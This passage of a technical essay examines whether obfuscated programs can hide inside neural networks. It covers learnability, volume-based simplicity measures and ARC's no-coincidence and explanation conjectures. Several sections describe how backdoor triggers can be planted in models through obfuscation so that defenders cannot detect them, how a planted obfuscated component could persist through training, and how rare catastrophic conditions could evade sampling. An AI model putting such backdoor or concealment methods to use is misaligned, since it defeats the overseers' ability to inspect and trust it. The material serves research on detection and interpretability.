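The method also works for less trivial functions, such as one round of Keccak. Each output bit of the round is a sum, modulo 2, of input bits and products of two input bits, and the sum may be flipped. Running the round on all 0s gives the constant terms. Inputs with a single 1 give the coefficients of the individual bits, and inputs with two 1s give those of the products. With 1,600 input bits, the learner needs 1,280,801 runs to get the complete formula for every output bit. After several rounds,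 the products contain so many bits that the method is infeasible.

An exact learner is also a perfect obfuscator under the definition of Barak and colleagues. Its output contains only information available through queries, so it meets their black-box condition even when the output is a formula that anyone can read.

This approach fails completely on PRFs. If a learner could predict $F_k$ on a new input even slightly better than chance, one could check the prediction with one more query, and repeating this would distinguish $F_k$ from a random function. Large networks can compute ciphers, so if those ciphers are secure, no efficient algorithm can learn every function that a large network can compute.

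### Approximate copies and rare inputs

The usual definition of learning requires less. In *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, an efficient algorithm receives random inputs with their outputs and must, with high probability, return a program that is wrong on at most a small fraction of inputs from the same source. Such a program can omit exactly what somebody wanted to hide. For example, Bob's $P_y$ accepts one input out of $2^{128}$, so a program that always outputs 0 is an excellent approximation.

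Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, use this weakness for defence. In their game, an attacker chooses a function $f$, and then a trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random. The attacker produces a function $f^*$ that differs from $f$ at $x^*$ but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. A defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, sees the full program of the function it receives, and must say which case it is.

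If the functions come from an efficiently learnable class and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the defender can nearly always win. The defender trains several copies on random samples from the program. These samples will probably miss the altered inputs, so most copies behave like the clean $f$. If most copies disagree with the program on the given input, the defender flags that input. This method detects the trigger when it is given as input, but doesn't find it in advance.

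Assuming iO and one-way functions, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The attacker obfuscates a PRF with one output bit. To make the altered version, the attacker uses a punctured key, which works everywhere except at $x^*$, hardcodes the wrong output there, and obfuscates the result. No efficient defender can tell the two versions apart noticeably better than by random guessing.

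Learning isn't always necessary either. Decision trees check one input bit at a time until they reach an answer. Suppose $f$ and $f^*$ are trees with at most 1,000 possible endpoints and disagree on at most one input in $2^{60}$. They also disagree on every input that follows the same two paths as $x^*$, so the paths must together contain at least 60 checks, and at least one must contain 30 or more. A random input reaches an endpoint at least 30 checks deep in the clean tree with probability at most $1{,}000/2^{30}$, about one in a million. The defender only has to count the checks on the given input and reject if there are 30 or more. This defense uses the program's structure, which an obfuscator would try to hide.

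Exact learnability is the strictest test in this section. It rules out gratuitous obfuscation in a useful sense, because anyone can replace the obfuscated program with the learner's version. It also rules out PRFs and most of the other functions for which obfuscation is interesting. However, it covers only narrow classes of functions, and one has to know in advance that the function belongs to one. For example, if the AND program also accepted one secret input, the 33 runs would almost certainly miss it. Approximate learnability covers more functions but guarantees nothing about rare inputs.

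### Descriptions that are found but not readable

A learner's version need not be clear. The definition of PAC learning accepts any program that runs in polynomial time, including another neural network.

Compression has the same limitation. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a method for compressing trained networks. A student network generates numbered batches of candidate training data from a known random seed. A teacher network picks one batch, the student trains on it, and the process repeats. The compressed form of the finished student is the list of chosen batch numbers. Someone who has the list and the seed can regenerate each chosen batch, repeat the training and get the same student without access to the teacher. Each choice takes few bits to record when the student already resembles the teacher.

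For language models of the usual proportions, the code takes about one bit per weight, or 125 megabytes for a billion weights. The best methods that round off the weights need up to four bits per weight. Among networks with equal loss, larger ones had shorter codes. Computing the code's length takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. Producing the list itself can be far slower, although Qiu and colleagues note that smaller batches speed it up but lengthen the code.

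Like a training script with its data and seed, the list is a short description that explains nothing about how the network works. The only known way to use it is to rerun the training, which reproduces the weights we wanted to understand.

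## Simplicity measured in the weights of a network

An obfuscator leaves a program's outputs unchanged, so no score based only on inputs and outputs can detect obfuscation. The loss, the number that training reduces, is one such score, so it is the same for a plain network and an obfuscated one that compute the same function. But small changes to the weights may affect the loss differently in the two networks. Gradient descent follows these effects, and a measure of the implementation can use them too.

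Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, argues that simplicity is a property of a function's implementation. He hypothesises that training searches for simple programs made of small parts. For example, a network can add modulo 113 by memorising the whole table, or by turning each number into an angle and adding the angles. Researchers found the angle method inside a small trained network. Both methods give the same answers on all 12,769 pairs of numbers, but the table takes about 87,000 bits to write out, while the angle method needs only a few frequencies and some trigonometry.

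In the comments on *Deep learning as program synthesis*, a reader objected that a network's weights are already a program, and that all networks with the same architecture have programs of the same length, the number of weights times their precision. On this view, "short programs" really means "simple functions". The reader added that performance on new data depends only on the function, so the table and the angles do equally well if they always give the same answers.

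Furman accepts that good performance depends on the learned function. But calling a function simple means only that a short program for it exists somewhere, and gradient descent has access only to the current weights and those close to them. Furman therefore places an "effective program" between the weights and the function. Furman compares the network to a configurable chip, whose configuration files all have the same length but produce circuits of very different sizes. Similarly, a network with many dead units, which never fire on any input, acts like a smaller network.

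Furman's level is the right one for obfuscation, since an obfuscator changes only the implementation. However, nobody has defined "effective program" precisely. Furman points out that one can smoothly change the weights of a network with some subroutine until it becomes a network without it, and there is no natural point at which the subroutine disappears. The measures below avoid this problem by assigning a number to each setting of the weights.

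### Norm and flatness

The norm measures the total size of the weights, usually as the sum of their squares. Many training methods include weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero. Furman credits weight decay with the modular addition network's switch from memorising to adding angles.

The implications of a low norm depend on the architecture. Musat's *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* proves that, for looped networks, the smallest norm that can produce a string matches $K$ up to a logarithmic factor. It also cites a proof by Jacot (2025) that relates the norm to Boolean circuit size. Neither result rules out obfuscation, because Alice's seeded program has a short description, so a looped network can print it with a small norm, and Keccak fits in a small circuit.

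The norm can also differ between networks that compute in essentially the same way. For example, if the correct output on input $x$ is $x$ itself, a network with two weights that outputs $abx$ gives the correct output whenever $ab = 1$. The norm is 2 for $a = b = 1$ and about 100 for $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$, though the two networks differ only in how much each weight scales its input.

Flatness is how slowly the loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum. Curvature, the usual measure of flatness, has the same problem. If the loss is $(ab-1)^2$, the curvature in the steepest direction is $2(a^2+b^2)$, which is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second. The loss doesn't rise at all along the curve $ab = 1$, but the steepest curvature doesn't reflect this.

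### Volume as a code length

Volume takes the flat directions into account. Let $W$ be the set of allowed weight settings, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the region around a minimum in which the loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above it. To describe the network to someone who knows the architecture, one only has to say which region the weights are in. This takes about

$$\log_2 \frac{\mathrm{Vol}(W)}{V(\varepsilon)} \text{ bits}.$$

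Weights drawn at random from $W$ land in the region with probability 2 to the power of minus this number. A learner that picks at random from the settings that fit its data is therefore more likely to pick an implementation with a shorter code.

Suppose a network has two weights between −1 and 1, and the tolerance is $\varepsilon = 2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. The code length depends on how the loss rises:

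| Rise in loss | Settings within the tolerance | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | both weights within about 0.001 of zero | 20.3 |
| $w_1^2$ | $w_1$ within 0.001 of zero, any $w_2$ | 10 |
| $w_1^4$ | $w_1$ within 0.03 of zero, any $w_2$ | 5 |

In the first row, each weight needs about ten bits of precision. In the second, $w_2$ has no effect, so it needs no bits. In the third, the loss rises so slowly near zero that five bits are enough for $w_1$.

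Each time one halves the tolerance, the code grows by 1 bit in the first row, half a bit in the second and a quarter of a bit in the third. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models with many equivalent settings, calls this rate the learning coefficient, $\lambda$. In general, for small $\varepsilon$,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1},$$

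where $c$ and $m$ are constants. If every weight matters and the minimum is shaped like a bowl, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) therefore reads it as an effective count of parameters, and treats it as a second notion of simplicity alongside description length. It also handles the rescaling example correctly, since $\lambda = 1/2$ everywhere on the curve $ab = 1$.

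Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, make the connection with codes precise. One way to send a dataset is to send a model first and then the data, encoded with the model's predictions. With $n$ examples, the model only needs a tolerance of about $1/n$. They prove that some code of this kind exceeds the ideal length by only about $\lambda \log n$, provided the architecture can represent the true source of the data.

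They also tested the idea on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. In theory, a network with $d$ weights needs about $\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ bits per weight. To estimate $\lambda$, they moved the weights randomly around their trained values and measured the average rise in loss. Models with higher estimates needed finer rounding, and the relationship was almost linear over much of training ($R^2 = 0.98$).

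This is good evidence that the estimates track something real, but Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates are sensitive to the procedure's settings and probably differ from the true values. The estimates rose during training, so by this measure the models became more complex as they learned.

None of this explains why networks do well on new data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) calls volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation of generalisation, because generalisation depends on data outside the training set. It treats the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias. The question about obfuscation depends only on whether plain implementations have more volume than obfuscated ones.

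### Programs that tolerate errors

Researchers studying simplicity bias measured how often random weights produced a given function. This frequency reflects the total volume of all the function's implementations. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, look at single implementations instead. They study Turing machines, a simple model of a computer, and place them in a continuous space by supposing that the universal machine running a program sometimes misreads the program's text. Each point in the space gives the probabilities of the possible misreadings, and ordinary programs are the points where all these probabilities are zero.

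Two programs that are right on every input can have different learning coefficients. Murfet and Troiani explain that as the data grow, a Bayesian learner increasingly favours the neighbourhood of the program with the smaller coefficient. If the coefficients differ by 10, then after a million examples the learner favours that neighbourhood by a factor of about $(10^6)^{10} = 10^{60}$, apart from lower-order corrections.

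The main example is a program with six instructions that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. There are 30 ways to change a single entry. When the program runs for two steps on six short inputs, 24 of these changes never affect the output if they occur as a single misreading. The loss is flat to second order in these 24 directions and in two more that combine changes to different instructions. It curves upwards in only the other four.

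So the coefficient rewards robustness, which isn't the same as clarity. Murfet and Troiani prove that if a program corrects every combination of up to $C$ errors in $d$ of its coordinates, the coefficient for those coordinates alone is at most

$$\frac{d}{2(C+1)}.$$

For the 24 harmless changes, this gives 6 instead of 12. But correcting errors generally takes extra machinery, such as several copies and a majority vote. A program could therefore get longer and harder to follow while its coefficient falls. (The bound doesn't cover errors in the correcting machinery itself.)

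The coefficient also depends on the choice of universal machine. If one adds a shortcut that recognises part of a program and looks up the result, the structure of that part no longer affects the coefficient. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine can change $K$, but Murfet and Troiani know of no comparable result for their measure.

### The cost of stored constants

Volume treats pseudorandom constants very differently from $K$, and this suggests a stronger version of the simplicity argument:

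1. An obfuscated program consists largely of constants that look random, such as encrypted values. Suppose a network stores $N$ bits of them and fails if any bit is wrong.
2. Fixing one bit halves the volume, so fixing $N$ bits adds $N$ bits to the code length.
3. A pseudorandom generator can't reduce this cost. The code specifies every weight separately and can't contain an instruction such as "run AES on this seed".
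4. The network could store a seed and generate the constants as it runs. But it would then have to contain the obfuscator, the seed and the plain program $P$, and anyone who read the weights could find $P$ there.

Under $K$, the 12 GB program from 2017 can have a description of less than a million bits if its randomness comes from a seed. Measured by volume, it takes up to $10^{11}$ bits with or without a seed. Premise 2 therefore looks much more plausible under volume.

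There are some ways around step 4. A network could contain a small obfuscated program that unpacks a larger one, so that $P$ never appears in plain form. The network would still have to store the small program's constants, so the amount it stores would depend on the size of the smallest obfuscated version, not on the length of the seed. A network can also safely generate any constants that aren't secret, such as the wiring of Goldreich's function, which can come from a public seed.

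Step 2 holds for volume but can fail for the learning coefficient. Suppose a network rounds a stored weight to 0 or 1 before using it. Small changes to the weight then have no effect, so the weight adds nothing to $\lambda$, although choosing between 0 and 1 still adds one bit to the code length measured by volume. ReLU units can do this rounding exactly over most of the weight's range. An obfuscated network that rounds all its constants could therefore have a low learning coefficient and a very long code, because $\lambda$ measures how fast the code grows as the tolerance shrinks, which is a poor guide to its length at any particular tolerance.

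### Counting all the obfuscated versions

The cost of $N$ bits applies to one particular obfuscated network, but a learner could end up with any of them. If the obfuscator's random bits have entropy $H$ and different random bits give different constants, there are about $2^H$ versions that compute the same function. Each takes up a fraction $2^{-N}$ of the volume, so together they take up

$$2^H \cdot 2^{-N} = 2^{-(N-H)}.$$

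The class as a whole takes only $N-H$ bits. The random bits cancel for the same reason they did for a learner that weights programs by $2^{-K}$. Using a short seed doesn't change the result, because the volume includes every version that works, however it was produced.

The correction can be very large. In encryption based on LWE, the ciphertext for a single bit might consist of 512 random numbers and one more number, computed by combining them with the secret key and adding a small error and the message. With 12 bits per number, this comes to 6,156 bits. The random numbers contribute 6,144 bits of entropy, and an error with eight equally likely values contributes 3. Subtracting this entropy leaves 9 bits for the class of ciphertexts with a given key and message, nearly 700 times fewer than for any one of them.

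There is a limit to the discount. Suppose an obfuscator can handle $2^k$ different functions, each with $2^H$ versions of $N$ bits. No version can belong to two functions, so $2^k \cdot 2^H \le 2^N$, and therefore

$$N - H \ge k.$$

Even with randomness, specifying the function takes at least $k$ bits. This limit also applies to plain programs, so it doesn't guarantee them an advantage.

Their advantage has to come from the parts of an obfuscated program that aren't random, mainly the machinery that evaluates it. In the 2017 example, if 99.9% of the bits were free to vary, the class would still take $10^8$ bits to specify, while the plain AND of 32 bits needs only 31 gates. That would be an overwhelming penalty, but nobody seems to have worked out $N-H$ for a real obfuscator. The penalty would be much smaller for an obfuscator with compact machinery and ciphertexts made almost entirely of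 free random bits.

Volume does little against ordinary clutter, since a weight that has no effect costs nothing.

### Small ciphers

Some obfuscation needs few constants. Bob's program $P_y$ stores a 256-bit constant $y$, which takes 128 more bits than the input $s$ stored by the plain program for the same function. Here $H$ is zero, because $s$ determines $y$. The rest of the difference between the two programs comes from the weights that compute $G$.

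Those weights take more bits to specify under volume than under $K$. A program can state one round of Keccak and repeat it 24 times, but an ordinary feed-forward network has to store every round separately. The weight between two working units that should not be connected also has to stay near zero, which requires precision. If Keccak needs one or two million nonzero weights, the whole network might take tens of millions of bits.

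A learner that strictly followed volume would not use that many bits for a function whose plain version needs far fewer. But someone who planted a cipher in a network with $10^{13}$ bits of weights would use only a few millionths of its capacity. Like $K$, volume does not rule out inherent hardness.

### Whether training follows volume

Volume in weight space determines what an ideal Bayesian learner finds, but gradient descent may find something else. Furman's example is a pseudorandom function. A large enough network can encode the function and its key in its weights, so a Bayesian learner with enough examples would find it. Gradient descent would not, because no efficient method can learn such functions from examples. Gradient descent also needs roughly $n^k$ steps to learn the XOR of $k$ out of $n$ input bits, even though that function is very simple.

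In both cases, gradient descent fails to find solutions that volume would allow. It would probably fail to find obfuscated programs too, because if the output improves only once nearly all the constants are right, there is no slope to follow before then. This reason to doubt that ordinary training produces strong obfuscation by accident doesn't depend on $N-H$ being large.

But Furman notes that what a network learns early in gradient descent affects what it learns later, which never happens with a Bayesian learner. Even so, Furman thinks there is a good chance that the Bayesian account provides about 80% of the explanation. One reason is that gradients vanish in flat directions, so gradient descent tends to get stuck in the same regions that have a large volume.

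The same effect could protect an obfuscated component that someone put into a network before further training. If the component rounds its constants, small changes to them don't affect the loss, so gradient descent on the loss alone would leave them in place. Weight decay would shrink the constants, but once the rounding began to fail, the gradient of the loss would push them back.

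## Whether a short program has a short explanation

An algorithm might be able to use an explanation that no human could read. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has built its research around this possibility. ARC uses "explanation" to mean information about a program's structure that an efficient procedure can use to account for some behaviour. Such an explanation may be as long and unreadable as the program itself.

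The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out its original hope in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022). GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and ARC hoped that 175 billion parameters would be enough to explain any one of its behaviours, such as the correlation between the words "happy" and "smile" in its output. If so, one could search for the explanation alongside the model. With random search, finding the explanation would take no longer than finding the model. With a search that improves the model in small steps, each step should require a change to the explanation no larger than the change to the model. ARC thought that if small-step search worked, gradient descent probably would too.

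ARC gave Conway's Game of Life as a counterexample. Its rules determine which cells of a grid live or die at each step, and they take perhaps 200 bits to state. But some correlation between distant cells might be explainable only by a particular pattern of 250 cells. Larger patterns can matter too, so the explanation can be arbitrarily longer than the rules.

The fix is to count computation as well as length. In the Game of Life, for example, a glider is a group of five cells that travels across the grid. Gliders can cause a strong correlation in a random grid only if they appear often, so a model large enough for them to matter does enough computation to produce them by chance. A search using the same amount of computation would find them too. A pattern that needs 250 cells to start in particular states has a $2^{-250}$ chance of being there at the start at any given place, so in a random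 grid of feasible size it would have to grow out of something more common. ARC therefore conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more work than finding and running the model.

Bob's program $P_y$ shows why the word "finding" is needed. Running the program takes little computation, but working out from its text which input it accepts requires inverting the generator. Bob, however, found the program by starting from that input, so anyone who watched him would have the explanation without inverting the generator.

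### Counting surprise

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes measuring explanations in bits. The total is the length of the explanation plus the surprise that remains given the explanation, where an event of probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2 (1/p)$ bits.

The worked example is a circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE on all 256 combinations:

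| What the explanation points out | Its own bits | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also match up | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Together, these patterns show that the bottom half of the circuit computes the negation of the top half, and a statement or its negation is always true. ARC had built the circuit by drawing the top half at random, copying it in negated form and joining the two. ARC sees no reason to expect a better explanation when the total surprise matches the amount of selection that went into producing a behaviour, so the best explanation of a circuit can be an account of how it was made.

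Hash functions are easy to explain under this scheme, because ARC's default is to treat their outputs as random until somebody points out structure. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers the probability that the hash function SHA-256 outputs only zeros. Easy arguments change the estimate by around $2^{-256}$, while an argument that changed it by $2^{-128}$ would be a major advance in cryptanalysis. So even a function that nobody can invert can have a very short explanation of how often its outputs occur, since the explanation doesn't require inverting the function.

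### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's belief that explanations exist comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. Mathematicians long believed without proof that every digit appears equally often in pi, because they saw no reason why some digits would appear more often than others. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns Gowers's principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone.

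Let $C$ be a reversible circuit that turns $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits. It has property $P$ if no input that ends in $n$ zeros gives an output that ends in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. If $C$ behaved like a random permutation, each would have a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of giving such an output, so the probability of $P$ would be roughly

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

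For $n = 10$ this is already about one in $10^{445}$. But some circuits do have $P$. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has $P$ because it turns final zeros into final ones.

The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier $V$, which receives a circuit $C$ and an advice string $\pi$, such that

- whenever $C$ has property $P$, $V$ accepts it with the help of some $\pi$ whose length is polynomial in the size of $C$;
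- if one draws a reversible circuit at random, there is a 99% chance that $V$ rejects it whatever the advice.

ARC suggests a concrete distribution of circuits with $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates each. Every gate is a random choice from the $8! = 40{,}320$ invertible functions on three bits. ARC suspects that the advice need only be slightly longer than the circuit.

The 99% matters because if $V$ had to reject every circuit without $P$, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC also thinks is false. This is because any ordinary circuit $A$ with $n$ input bits can be turned into a reversible circuit on $3n$ bits that has $P$ if and only if $A$ never outputs 1. The reversible circuit splits its input into blocks $u$, $v$ and $w$ of $n$ bits each, leaves $u$ and $v$ alone, and flips all of $w$ unless $A(u) = 1$. An input that ends in $n$ zeros therefore gives an output that ends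 in $n$ zeros exactly when $A(u) = 1$.

Now let $A$ be $P_y$, built from a local generator so that it is shallow. The reversible circuit almost surely has $P$ with Alice's random $y$, and it lacks $P$ with Bob's. No efficient test can tell the two circuits apart, but $V$ doesn't need to. It must accept Alice's circuit, and it can also accept Bob's, because very few random circuits leave two thirds of their bits unchanged.

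ARC gives a similar example, a circuit that leaves the first $n$ bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the rest. Such a circuit has $P$ with probability about $1/e$, so pointing out the unchanged bits has to be enough for $V$, even though $P is often false for these circuits. The advice is therefore weaker than a proof, because it only has to point out structure that makes $P$ unsurprising.

### The seed as a certificate

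Suppose Alice has a plain reversible circuit $C_0$ with property $P$, and advice $\pi_0$ that $V$ accepts. She obfuscates the circuit with random bits $r$ and publishes $C = O(C_0; r)$. Since obfuscation preserves the function, $C$ also has $P$, though a reader may have no idea why. But $(C_0, \pi_0, r)$ is a certificate that anyone can check:

1. Run $O$ on $C_0$ with the random bits $r$, and compare the result with $C$ bit by bit.
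2. Run $V$ on $C_0$ and $\pi_0$.

Both steps take polynomial time, because the obfuscator is efficient. So the explanation of a circuit's behaviour still exists after obfuscation, but it is hard to find, because indistinguishability obfuscation hides $C_0$ from every efficient algorithm. This is an inference from ARC's definitions, not a published theorem.

The enlarged verifier must still not accept too many random circuits. If $r$ comes from a short seed, as in the construction that gave Alice's program a short description, a counting argument shows that it doesn't. With $n = 128$, a random circuit from ARC's distribution takes about 60 million bits to write down. If $C_0$ takes at most a million bits and the seed takes 128, the enlarged verifier accepts fewer than $2^{1{,}000{,}130}$ additional circuits, which is less than one in $2^{58{,}000{,}000}$ of the possible circuits.

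The counting can fail if the obfuscator uses real coin flips, since with enough of them it might be able to produce a large share of all circuits. The certificate is still safe if $\pi_0$ contains an actual proof that $C_0$ has $P$, because the enlarged verifier then never accepts a circuit without $P$ by this route.

The seed alone is enough. By the counting argument for coin flips, fewer than one random circuit in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than itself. A verifier could therefore accept $C$ whenever $\pi$ is a fast program that prints $C$ and is more than 20 bits shorter than $C$. With a suitable $\pi$, it can accept every circuit whose time-bounded complexity $K^t$ is even slightly below the maximum, whether or not anyone obfuscated it, so no such circuit can be a counterexample to the conjecture.

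But a certificate of this kind only shows that $C$ isn't random, without explaining why $P$ holds. ARC acknowledges that some verifier might satisfy the conjecture using advice that can't naturally be read as describing structure. The conjecture is therefore true for short programs, but for a disappointing reason, and the interesting cases are circuits with no short, fast description.

Those circuits may still have short descriptions that are slow to unpack. If fewer than one circuit in $2^k$ has property $P$, one can specify such a circuit by its position in a list of all circuits with $P$, which saves about $k$ bits. Making the list takes exponential time, so an efficient verifier can't use this description. The rarity of $P$ thus guarantees a lower $K$ but not a lower $K^t$.

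### Equivalent circuits that nobody made

Canetti, Chamon and colleagues, in *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing*, propose a very different way to obfuscate reversible circuits. They apply a long series of small random changes, none of which affects what the circuit computes. For example, they can insert the same gate twice in a row anywhere, because each gate undoes itself. The obfuscated circuit has as many wires as the original, and the number of gates grows by a factor polynomial in the number of wires and the security parameter.

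An obfuscator for random circuits of limited length would provably be enough to obfuscate all circuits, under a new assumption. The assumption concerns a circuit that is cut in two, with a random circuit $R$ and then its reverse, which cancels it, inserted at the cut. The first part and $R$ are together replaced by a long random circuit that computes the same thing, and the reverse of $R$ and the second part are replaced in the same way. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell the result from a long random circuit equivalent to the original. Nobody knows how to sample such circuits efficiently, so the assumption might be impossible to refute by experiment even if it is false. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (2026) builds on this approach for quantum circuits but leaves the design of secure local changes to future work.

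For an obfuscator like this, the list of changes is a certificate, because anyone can undo the changes one at a time to recover $C_0$. A random circuit that computes the same function as $C_0$ comes with no such list, and a short one may not exist. *Circuit complexity and functionality* (2023) argues that equivalent circuits generally fall into separate groups that local changes preserving function and size cannot connect.

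Allowing the size to change wouldn't fully solve this. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (2013) proves this result for circuits made of two standard kinds of reversible gate. If every pair of equivalent circuits had a short chain of changes connecting them, that chain would be a quickly checkable proof of their equivalence, and NP would equal coNP. So unless NP equals coNP, some circuits are equivalent to a plain circuit but have no short chain of changes connecting them to it.

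If the conjecture fails, circuits like these are more likely to be the cause than anything an obfuscator produced. The security goal of Canetti and colleagues is that an efficient observer shouldn't be able to tell an obfuscated circuit from a suitably processed random equivalent, even though the obfuscated circuit has a certificate and the random one may not.

### Is the conjecture true?

The most natural objection is that some facts about programs have no reason. Wolfram takes a similar view of computation, that there is often no quicker way to learn what a simple system will do than to run it. If a cellular automaton dies out after exactly 100 steps, there may be no explanation beyond the run itself.

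Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, replies that one should weigh a coincidence against the length of its statement. If it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility that ought to happen 1% of the time, about 10 of the 1,024 possibilities will come true by chance, and nobody should expect reasons for them. ARC chose $P$ to rule out this kind of coincidence. With $n = 128$, there are about $2^{60{,}000{,}000}$ circuits in ARC's distribution, but the estimated probability of $P$ is $e^{-2^{128}}$, or roughly one in 2 to the power of $5 \times 10^{38}$, so chance alone should not produce even one circuit that satisfies $P$.

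This is a good answer to the claim that $P$ might hold for no reason, but it is less convincing as an argument that the reason is short. Even if every circuit with $P$ has structure that explains it, that structure may take exponentially many bits to write down. ARC found very obvious structure in its experiments with small circuits that have $P$, but one would expect that in small circuits. ARC also looked at famous theorems and conjectures and nearly always found a heuristic argument about as simple as the statement. One exception was the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square grids of 1s and −1s with perpendicular rows. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC could not find a simple argument for it.

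*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* tests the conjecture by strengthening it. A circuit $C$ is a false positive if it lacks $P$ but $V$ accepts some advice for it. Whether $C$ is a false positive is a question in NP, so one can translate it into the question whether another circuit, $f(C)$, lacks $P$. If $C$ has $P$, it is not a false positive, so $f(C)$ also has $P$, and $V$ accepts some advice for each. The new verifier requires accepted advice for both circuits, so it can wrongly accept $C$ only if $C$ and $f(C)$ are both false positives. Repeating this construction brings the 99% as close as one likes to the best possible share. The argument needs the extra assumption that the translated circuits don't all happen to be false positives, and the computation needed for checking may grow exponentially as the error shrinks.

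The post's author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false, while Hilton finds the strengthened version plausible. Refuting the conjecture would be hard, because a refutation would prove NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, since one can never quite rule out that some circuit has $P$ by luck. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have proved or refuted it.

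### From circuits to random networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, look for neural networks that could replace random reversible circuits. The networks' outputs on different inputs must be nearly independent, because otherwise a property that looks rare wouldn't be a coincidence. They prove that very wide networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages to zero on normally distributed inputs.

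Ordinary ReLUs fail the test because their output is never negative. Two inputs with correlation 0 have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and in a deep network all inputs end up looking alike. Subtracting $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.4$ from each ReLU's output makes a correlation of 0.5 fall to 0.43 and then to 0.36, and eventually the correlation shrinks by about a quarter per layer. The tanh function works without a shift. The coincidence Dunbar and Aaronson propose is that no input from a given set produces an output whose entries are all negative.

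They write that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits can be common and we should expect them inside AI models. That seems too strong, because the conjecture covers every circuit with $P$, and a few very rare ones without short advice would make it false. The networks in question also lack the usual bias towards simple functions, which is strongest in ReLU networks. For most response functions, the proof requires the width to grow exponentially with depth, which doesn't happen in any practical network.

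### Competing with sampling

Even if mathematical coincidences have explanations, a trained network has also learned facts about the world. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of an election, and nothing in its weights explains the election. Treating "the model behaves nicely when asked" as the same kind of unexplained fact would defeat the purpose of looking for explanations. But requiring an explanation for everything is no better. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning how the two are connected, and deriving both from gravity could take far more computation than training did.

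ARC used to think that explanations would have to divide their limited capacity between such facts. It dropped this view in 2026, in replies to critics that were apparently written by its executive director. ARC now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to take as given only simple facts about the data. A network with a trillion weights should have a single explanation of about a trillion parameters, good for answering typical questions about the network. *Returning to ARC*, a post by the director, calls the research programme "an ambitious bet".

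ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states the new aim. Let $M_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$. The obvious way to estimate its average output is to run it on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs. ARC conjectures that for every $\theta$ there is an explanation $\pi$, at most a constant factor longer than $\theta$, with which an estimator $\mathbb{G}$ does as well in the same time:

$$\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)].$$

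The estimator must work from the network's structure rather than from samples, a condition ARC has not yet formalized. The full version gives the network a second input and requires the estimator to do well on average over random choices of that input, so that $\pi$ cannot simply contain the answer.

Bob's program meets this standard without revealing anything. It outputs 1 on one input in $2^{128}$, so its average and variance are both about $2^{-128}$. An estimate of 0 has a squared error of $2^{-256}$, which is within the bound until $1/\varepsilon^2$ exceeds $2^{128}$. At that point, the estimator has time to try every input.

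ARC mainly wants to do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. Sampling would take around $10^{18}$ runs to observe a catastrophe. Someone who can see the three conditions can estimate each probability from about a million runs and multiply them. If somebody has obfuscated the three conditions together, this shortcut still exists but may be infeasible to find.

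ARC therefore also has a version in which an explaining algorithm runs alongside training, with the same random seed and about as much time. If the training procedure itself builds a plain program and then obfuscates it, the explaining algorithm can repeat the first step and give the plain program to the estimator. ARC doesn't require the estimator to verify the explanation, so neither algorithm has to rerun the obfuscator.

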